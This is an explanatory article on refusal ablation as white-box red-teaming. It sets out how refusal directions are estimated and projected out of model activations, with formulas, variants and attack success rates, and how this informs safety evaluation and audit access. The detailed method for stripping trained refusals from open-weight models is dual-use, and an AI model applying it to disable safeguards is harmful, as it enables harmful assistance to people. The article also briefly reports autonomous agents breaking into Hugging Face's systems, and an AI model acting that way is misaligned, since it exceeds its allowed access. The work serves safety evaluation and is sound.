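# Refusal Ablation as White-Box Red-Teaming: Testing Whether a Model's Safeguards Survive Editing

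## What refusal ablation is and what a tester learns from it

Refusal ablation removes a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Many chat models refuse because of a pattern in the numbers they compute while reading a request, and someone with access to those numbers can estimate the pattern and remove it. People who do this to get an unrestricted model usually call it "abliteration". Safety evaluators use it to test how easily the refusals can be removed and what the model will tell people without them.

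Refusal ablation is a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is white-box when the attackers can read or change the inside of the model, not just type into it. The attack targets a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In refusal ablation, the safeguard is the refusal that the developer trained into the model.

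### How a chat model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents, and the model learns much of what they contain, including dangerous chemistry. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

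Models learn to refuse at these later stages. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic recipe, which is to fine-tune on harmful queries paired with refusals. The training data doesn't label which feature of a query makes it harmful, so the model learns to associate refusal with harmless cues as well as harmful ones. If many of the refused queries open with "how do I make", that phrase could itself trigger refusals. The model then refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

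Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: by imitation of good answers, by imitation of answers that begin with written reasoning about safety, and by preference optimisation, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with, as judged by another model. On one standard set of requests, some plain and some disguised, this rate was 65.5% before training. It fell to 34.3% with imitation of good answers, 6.7% with safety reasoning added, and 1.2% with preference optimisation. Refusals of harmless requests that merely look dangerous rose from 6% to between 34% and 60%, depending on the method.

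Some developers have moved away from flat refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that an earlier model, o3, answered a question about igniting fireworks material when it was worded in dry, technical terms but refused when it was worded more bluntly. In training GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a harmless partial answer could score higher than a bare refusal. Counting only refusals will therefore misjudge a model trained this way.

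Training of this kind changes what a model does with its knowledge but is not designed to delete that knowledge. NIST warns that attackers can later target these interventions to recover harmful capabilities.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, then processes these lists through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. An activation usually contains thousands of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

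A direction in the space often corresponds to something a person would recognise, while a single number in the list seldom does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, which comes from language models of 2013. Subtracting the point for "queen" from the point for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", so a step from male to female works from more than one starting word. A point can also lie far along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the Matterhorn scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

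The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts in general as directions. It holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee and colleagues list models that represent the days of the week in a circle. They also describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from its activations using linear probes, simple detectors that each look along one direction. The probes were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. So whether a concept has a direction depends on the model, the layer, the test data and how the researcher defines the concept.

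Refusal therefore needed its own evidence, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provided for 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The term "refusal direction" comes from that paper and means the direction along which activations for harmful and harmless requests differ and which also drives the refusal. In principle, a model might instead represent a request's harmfulness along one direction and trigger refusal along another.

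### Estimating the direction and projecting it out

The usual estimate is the difference in means. The evaluator runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts the second average from the first:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Averaging removes much of the variation between requests, such as differences in length or phrasing, provided the two sets are otherwise alike. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector r, which has length 1 and points in the same direction as d.

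For any activation x, the dot product r·x (multiply matching entries, then add up) measures how far x lies along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

x' = x − r(r·x)

The new vector x' has no component along r. Taking the dot product of r with both sides of x' = x − (r·x)r gives r·x' = r·x − (r·r)(r·x), which is zero because r·r = 1 for a unit vector. The component of x perpendicular to r is unchanged.

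A simplified example with invented values shows this. Suppose a model's activations hold only two numbers, where the first rises with the amount of chemistry in a request and the second rises with its harmfulness. A question about making poison gas has activations (3, 5), and a question about making soap has activations (3, 1). The difference is (0, 4), which scaled to length 1 gives r = (0, 1).

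| Request | Activation x | r·x | After projection, x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making poison gas | (3, 5) | 5 | (3, 0) |
| Making soap | (3, 1) | 1 | (3, 0) |
| Baking bread | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |

The projection removes the only difference between the gas and soap questions, which was on the second axis. They are now at the same point, so no later step in this small model can treat them differently. The bread and soap questions remain as distinct as they were, because their positions on the chemistry axis have not changed.

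The direction doesn't have to line up with either axis. If the harmless request is at (1, 2) and the harmful one is at (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The requests' dot products with r are 2.2 and 7.2, and subtracting those multiples of r moves both requests to (−0.32, 0.24).

With one request on each side, the projection makes the two points coincide, but with hundreds it makes only the averages coincide. Individual requests stay scattered around those averages, and the harmful group may still spread differently from the harmless one. The difference in means ignores that spread, as Brugere, Jiang and colleagues point out in *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against ablation. The projection therefore removes the direction it is given exactly, but that direction is an estimate and can miss part of what separates the two groups.

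### Who has the access to do this

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort tests by how much access the tester has to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only write inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's parameters (the trained numbers, also known as weights) and activations, and can train the model further. Grey-box access covers the range between. One form of it, "de facto white-box" access, lets an auditor run any procedure on a model without being able to copy the parameters. A black-box tester cannot perform refusal ablation because they cannot see the model's activations.

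NIST defines terms such as "white-box" by what an attacker knows. Under its strictest wording, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model, but someone who downloads a model rarely has that knowledge. Arditi et al. and Brugere et al. still call ablation a white-box attack. The capability that matters in practice is the ability to modify the parameters, which NIST lists separately as "model control".

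Everyone has that ability with an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define such a model as one whose parameters the public can download. They distinguish it from "open source" because the developer typically withholds the training data and training pipeline. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that users of a hosted system see only the text they send and the text they get back, while the procedure in between is hidden and may involve several models and extra processing. When such a system declines a request, users cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

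A hosted model can have protections besides its own refusals. Brugere and colleagues mention input filters, rate limits, monitoring and access that the provider can revoke. These protections no longer hold once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that a developer may ship a filter with the weights, but users can trivially disable it. The developer also can't recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. After release, the only remaining protection is what the developer built into the parameters, which for most models means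 trained refusal. The stakes are also rising, because the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

How much access a tester has to a model is separate from how the developer releases it. A developer has white-box access to its own hosted model and may well want to ablate it, for instance because weights can leak, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

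### Threat models and the tester's three questions

A result of this kind means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, a proposed defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise begin with the developer stating what the safeguards must prevent, against which threat actors and under which assumptions.

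In Brugere and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the open weights, a private collection of harmful and harmless requests, and unlimited computing time. The defender may alter the model once, before release, and never sees the attacker's requests. The threat model excludes harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that makes a model comply with harmful requests, so a defence that does well in their trials may still fail against it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) consider two other people. A malicious one fine-tunes a model to extract details about biological weapons, and a well-meaning one fine-tunes it for ordinary work and accidentally weakens its safeguards.

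Within a threat model, a tester may use ablation to find out how fragile the refusal is, what the model can do without it, or whether a particular defence holds. People treat these as one question, but each needs its own test.

The tester measures how fragile refusal is by comparing the attack success rate before and after a simple edit. One successful edit shows that refusal can be removed with little effort. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the tester may have estimated the refusal direction badly. Neither result shows how dangerous the model is. A very small model might answer every question about weapons after the edit, but if its answers are confidently wrong, they are of little use to a criminal.

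To find out what the model can do, the tester measures whether its answers are correct, first with the safeguards in place and then without them. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap. For this test, the choice of removal method matters less than whether it removes the safeguards with as little damage to the model as possible, since any damage will look like missing knowledge and make the model seem safer than it is.

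If one standard edit fails against a defence, the tester learns only that the defence stops that edit. A fair test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, and it needs the same attacks run on the undefended model for comparison. It also needs a check on how the defended model behaves otherwise. Brugere and colleagues warn that the classifiers that score harm count gibberish and evasion as safe, so a model that the defence has broken can look well protected. They therefore score each defence against the strongest attack that still leaves the model coherent, and they measure over-refusal and general ability as well as harm.

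## The argument for testing safeguards by editing the model

In most red-teaming of language models, a tester searches for prompts that make the model give harmful help, often using another model to generate them. This search can prove that the model fails, but it can't rule out failures that the tester never thought to look for. Che and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour that a prompt test finds as a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour, which may be much worse.

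Further searching can raise the bound, but nobody can try every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^100 different 20-token prompts, far more than there are particles in the known universe.

A clean result still has some value, which Kaur (2026) quantifies in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a tester sends 520 independent prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench test set, and the model complies with none of them. If the model's true rate of compliance with such prompts is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^520, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 0.57%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about 1 in 174 such prompts. A model that complied with 1 in 1,000 would still pass the test 59% of the time.

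Even this bound covers only prompts like the ones in the test. Real users write different prompts, and Kaur shows that a clean result puts no limit on harm from those prompts unless the tester can justify an assumption linking them to the test prompts. Attackers are a harder case still, because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it, rather than drawing prompts at random.

### Why a tester would go inside the model

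Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access because it gives them better ways to search for failures. With the weights, an auditor can compute a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would shift the output, and use it to look for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also change activations directly, which makes some failures easier to find because models represent abstract concepts in their activations. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

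Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model tailors its answers to each user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples where the model doesn't seem to do this. If no detector could recover the user's politics from the activations, the auditor would have much stronger evidence, since a model can hardly adjust its answers to something it doesn't represent.

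The reason to edit a model, and not only look inside it, is that attackers edit models. Casper and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable safeguards. Developers have tried to make models resist such changes, but according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these measures. Not every misuser needs the skill to edit a model, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person can modify a model and pass the result to many others. They add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for those the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

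Che and colleagues propose testing language models under attacks more severe than prompts. They call these attacks tampering, meaning any change to a model's weights or activations that may weaken its safeguards. They compare such testing to the way engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

The analogy is helpful but imperfect. Load is a single quantity, so a floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but attacks can't all be ranked on one scale. A prompt affects a model's answer only through the activations, so an attacker who could set every activation could reproduce the effect of any prompt. Editing in general is therefore at least as powerful as prompting. But refusal ablation is only one edit, and safeguards that survive it might still fail against a clever prompt.

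### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that evaluators need edit tests for any model whose weights are public or may become public, because attackers can edit such a model. This holds whether or not edit tests predict how the unedited model responds to prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. It adds that few evaluators do this and that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

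"May become public" covers many hosted models. Weights can leak, and a developer can decide at any time to publish a proprietary model's weights, as Tse and colleagues point out. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Customers with only this access can't project out a direction, so harmful fine-tuning is a more realistic test there than ablation.

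The strong conclusion is that edit tests put an upper limit on the risk from every model, including one that never leaves its developer's servers, because a model that withstands edits should also withstand prompts. Only experiments can show whether it does. Che and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning usually worked at least as well as the best prompt attack they tried, but they tested only versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not try refusal ablation.

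A test that every model fails also can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur works through the odds for an edit that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model survives that edit, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were before the test. If the edit breaks 90% of both groups, survival doesn't change the odds. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they studied, so ablation may well break hosted models whether or not they resist prompts.

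This difficulty doesn't arise for open-weight models, because attackers can make the edit themselves, so a model that fails the test is unsafe in that respect. For hosted models, edit tests are more informative about capability than about refusal. A developer who finds that a hosted model complies with 95% of harmful requests after ablation learns little about what users can obtain. But if the model still can't give a correct answer after an edit that removed its refusals without damaging it, that is good evidence that prompts won't extract one either.

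### Objections to counting the edited model

Edit tests are relevant to some hosted models because their weights may leak or be published later, or because customers can fine-tune them. Developers of other hosted models might object that their users can't edit the model. But white-box work can also produce attacks that ordinary users could copy. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had optimised using the internals of an open model and then tried on the hosted ones. This is a good argument for giving a hosted model's auditors the same tools, but the prompts they find would be much more direct evidence against the model than its behaviour after an edit.

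Tests of an edited model are relevant to deciding whether to publish the original's weights, because anyone who has those weights can make the same easy edits. This is true even if, as another objection claims, the edited model is a different model whose answers are no evidence about the original. There is also good reason to think those answers show what information the original contains. Projecting out a direction removes information from the activations and adds no information about chemistry, so if the edited model correctly explains a synthesis, the chemistry was already in the original. Fine-tuning provides weaker evidence, because the training examples may themselves add information.

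The objection is stronger when the test is meant to predict how the original model will respond to prompts. Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompt attacks and tampering may work through different mechanisms. If they do, the success of one kind of attack is weak evidence that the other will succeed.

Whether refusals are easy to remove matters little if the model has no dangerous knowledge. But evaluators need to get past the refusals to find that out, because a model that refuses to answer looks much like one that doesn't know the answer. Charnock and colleagues describe an alternative to editing, in which the developer gives evaluators a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Where no such version is available, ablation can approximate one. Evaluators need not test every small model this way. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose capabilities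 in risky fields are close to the frontier.

### Publishing results and protecting weights

Publishing the results of an edit test could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues warn that full evaluation transcripts may contain hazardous details, such as information about specific pathogens, or expose weaknesses in a safeguard. They suggest redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the results and showing the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

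Publishing a test that uses a standard edit gives attackers little extra help, because the method is already public. Tse and colleagues list red teams' ability to use the same tools as their adversaries among the benefits of open weights. Casper and colleagues argued in 2026 that managing the risks of open-weight models can become a rigorous science only if researchers are open about their methods and evaluations. People deciding whether to build on a model also need to know whether its safeguards are easy to remove.

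A new attack that defeats one particular defence calls for more caution. The developer of a hosted model can repair the weakness before the tester publishes, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do so after release, so the best time to run such a test is before then. The tester can then publish the success rate and the general type of attack, but leave out the harmful answers and the exact settings.

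Outside auditors might also leak the weights or what they learn about the model, at least when the model is hosted. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal details of its architecture. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes several protections. One is de facto white-box access, which the developer provides through an interface to its own servers. For refusal ablation, auditors could submit requests, have the server apply the projection, and receive only the answers. They could also develop tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. If auditors need fuller access, they can work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can bind them to confidentiality,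 as in financial auditing. The interface is the least settled part, because some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights.

For now, auditors rarely get this far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers who had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

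### The case for black-box audits

Black-box access also has advantages, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains. It exposes little of the developer's technology or private data. The same test works on models with different architectures, so auditors can compare systems and repeat the test after an update. It costs less than deeper inspection and tests the system that people will actually use. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. Their comparison is a useful counterweight to the one with buildings, because a crash test is severe but needs no access to the engine.

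Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum auditors should have and accept that some audits need more, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. The access an auditor needs depends largely on what the auditor wants to establish. The rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women are averages, which an auditor can estimate from a sample of queries. Cen and Alur also consider requirements about a maximum, such as that the most harmful output over a whole set of inputs stays below some limit. An auditor can disprove such a claim with one bad output but can't prove it from a sample of good ones without further assumptions about the model. The claim that a model's refusals will hold against any attacker is of this kind.

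Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the audited model it could access. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than access to the internals.

The second task was to detect when a developer had secretly replaced a model's response with its response to a different input. Networks that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had, while networks that saw the internals beat chance. The audited models were small classifiers, but the result qualifies one of Cen and Alur's points, because black-box evidence describes the real system only if the developer passes on its real answers.

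The third task was to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the networks averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on other kinds. On one of the other kinds, the networks scored worse when they had access to more of the model, perhaps because they had learned details peculiar to their training examples.

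So more access doesn't always make a better audit, and extra queries can sometimes make up for not seeing the activations. The experiments are less relevant to edit tests, because the networks only read activations and didn't change the models. Extra queries can't show what a model would do without its refusals unless the developer also supplies a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues would match access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model whose capabilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation.

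## What intervention experiments show about how refusal is stored

Refusal ablation fairly tests a safeguard only if the direction it removes is what causes the model to refuse. A difference in means doesn't establish this, because any two sets of requests will have one.

Finding that the direction separates harmful from harmless requests doesn't establish it either. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained linear probes on nine open-weight models to distinguish questions that are politically sensitive in China from matched questions on other topics. The probes were right every time on the questions they were trained on, but so were probes trained to distinguish food from technology, and even probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 questions and 4,096 numbers in each activation, some direction will separate almost any two groups. On questions outside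 the training set, the probes were right 73–100% of the time with real labels and about half the time with shuffled ones.

### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the activations and observing how the models responded. They tested 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In tests on 100 harmful requests, removing the refusal direction made the models answer requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, in tests that also used 100 requests.

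If the only evidence came from removing the refusal direction, the model might have stopped refusing because the edit damaged it more generally. If the only evidence came from adding the direction, the edit could have pushed the activations so far that the model refused through a mechanism it never normally uses. The two results together are much harder to explain in these ways, because refusal decreases when the direction is removed and increases when the same direction is added.

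The two tests don't show that refusal depends on this direction alone. Even if removing the direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal, changing another part of the model might also stop refusal.

The measured effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. In a further test on Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate after removal was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, so the edited model may have lost its trained refusals but still followed the written instruction. Anyone who has the weights can delete the prompt, so 79.9% is the better measure of how fragile the trained refusal is.

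### When zero is the wrong target

Plain projection sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that zero need not mean "no refusal". A model's typical activations can lie far from zero, even on harmless requests. They therefore move the component to its average value on harmless requests instead. If m is the average activation on those requests, the corrected edit is:

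x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

The added constant makes the function affine rather than strictly linear. In the earlier invented example, the harmless request was at (1, 2) and the harmful one at (4, 6). Plain projection moved both to (−0.32, 0.24), far from both starting points. The corrected edit moves both to (1, 2), where the harmless request started.

Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten models, including Llama 3 70B. The correction mattered most in a recurrent model, which processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary. Plain projection made this model produce strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected edit made it answer a harmful request coherently. A tester who tried only plain projection would have seen no harmful answers and might have attributed that to the safeguard.

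Refusal directions can exist outside transformers, the design behind most chat models, despite the recurrent model's failure. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Falcon-Mamba, which lacks the attention mechanism that transformers use to pass information between tokens. A single rotation mapped the refusal representation from a transformer's activation space into Falcon-Mamba's, where it still controlled refusal.

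### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many directions that mediate refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction does. They used optimisation, instead of averaging activations, to search for directions that cause refusal when added, stop it when removed, and have little effect on answers to harmless requests. They ran the search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

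They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given N directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, a cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more room: 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the smallest.

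Five perpendicular directions could still be five ways of interfering with one mechanism. If r·v = 0, removing v from an activation leaves its component along r unchanged at that point, but later layers compute new updates from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other also became weaker in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The search found several directions that came close to meeting this condition and still broke refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better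 than removing the difference in means.

This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend entirely on the difference in means. It is weaker evidence about how a model normally refuses, because an optimiser might find directions that ordinary text never affects. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The resulting prompts suppressed it and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction. The directions may also be less distinct than they seem, because the search trained all of them towards the same target answers.

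In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refused request, including hate speech, help with crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but far from identical.

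Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a complaint that the question made no sense. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found separate directions for refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety. Adding either one generally raised the refusal rate, and the choice affected the reason the model gave.

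Results varied much more when Joad and colleagues removed a single direction. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful requests that each model then stopped refusing.

| Requests used to estimate the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
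| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The mixture also yields only one direction, yet removing it stopped most refusals in all three models. So removing a single direction can disable most refusals even when many directions influence them, and a tester can easily estimate the wrong direction.

Both sides of the dispute could be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses when the contributions along three independent directions total at least 5, and a harmful request contributes 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. Removing the largest contribution leaves 3, so the model complies. Removing either of the others leaves at least 5, so it still refuses. But adding 5 along any of the three would make it refuse a harmless request. The directions would therefore look interchangeable when added, even though removing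 them would show that one matters more than the others.

Joad and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation based on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation into a few active features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features tied to particular topics or styles. A direction estimated from a mixture of requests may capture more of the core.

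### Redundancy and the value of surviving an edit

Refusal can be redundant in two ways, which have different consequences for a tester. Many parts of a model may contribute to the same direction, or refusal may continue by another route after that direction is removed.

OLMo-3-7B, an open model, has the first kind of redundancy. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much each of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, contributes to refusal. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total contribution, the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Yet removing one direction from the activations that all the heads write to cut the refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero. Spreading a signal over many heads therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can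 edit those activations.

Layers can be redundant in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing each layer's own refusal direction gives an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful requests. Leaving the layer with the most influential direction unedited gives 98%, so no single layer is essential to the edit.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports redundancy among individual neurons. Two methods for selecting the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal produced sets that overlapped by only 3–6% in four models, yet either set was enough to install refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that redundancy varies between models. In each of four models, 28–48% of the components reproduced at least 88% of the full effect of steering refusal. The remaining components had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, with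 success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%, but their success rate was 17.8% in a Mistral model and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B.

Backup routes are a bigger problem for a tester. According to Joad and colleagues' summary, the "hydra" features described in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) stay dormant until something suppresses earlier features. A tester who estimates the refusal direction from the unedited model would miss them.

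Training can also move the refusal signal. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model against freshly updated attack prompts. The most effective refusal direction moved from a late layer to an early one, but the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the candidate directions occupy, stayed near 1.24. A tester who looked only in the original layer might have mistaken the move for resistance to ablation.

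These findings make a failed edit even harder to interpret. A backup route may have taken over, or the tester may have estimated the direction from the wrong requests. The choice of requests can matter a lot: in Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 0.4% for hate speech and 81.1% for the mixture. A model that still refuses after the edit has therefore passed only a weak test. But a successful edit shows that refusal is fragile, however many other directions exist.

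Refusal that rests on several directions may still not be robust, because an attacker can remove more than one. Suppose the developer of the invented model above raised all three contributions to 4, for a total of 12. The model would still refuse after losing any one of them, which leaves 8, but not after losing any two, which leaves 4. Continued refusal after a single removal would therefore show that an attacker has to do more work, but not how much more.

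### Recognising harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two groups may mix a signal that the request is harmful with a signal to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these signals by studying harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

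Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The model seemed to represent harmfulness first and then refusal, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

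Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so that test doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it as "No".

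A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers this question rather than refusing to answer it, so the direction that produces "No" may not control refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction triggers words that express refusal, whose meaning depends on the context, and agreed that it remains unclear whether models represent declining to answer as such. The objection weakens the claim that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement intact, because a push towards the word "No" would give the same result. It weakens the finding about harmfulness less, because a direction that merely triggered refusal should not produce "Certainly".

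That finding may not hold for every model. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that used random directions of the same size for comparison.

Even where the signals for harm and refusal are separate, one can affect the other. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that suppressing features for harmful content also suppresses refusal features further downstream. An edit that blocked recognition of harm could therefore stop refusals too, but it would differ from one that removed only the signal to refuse.

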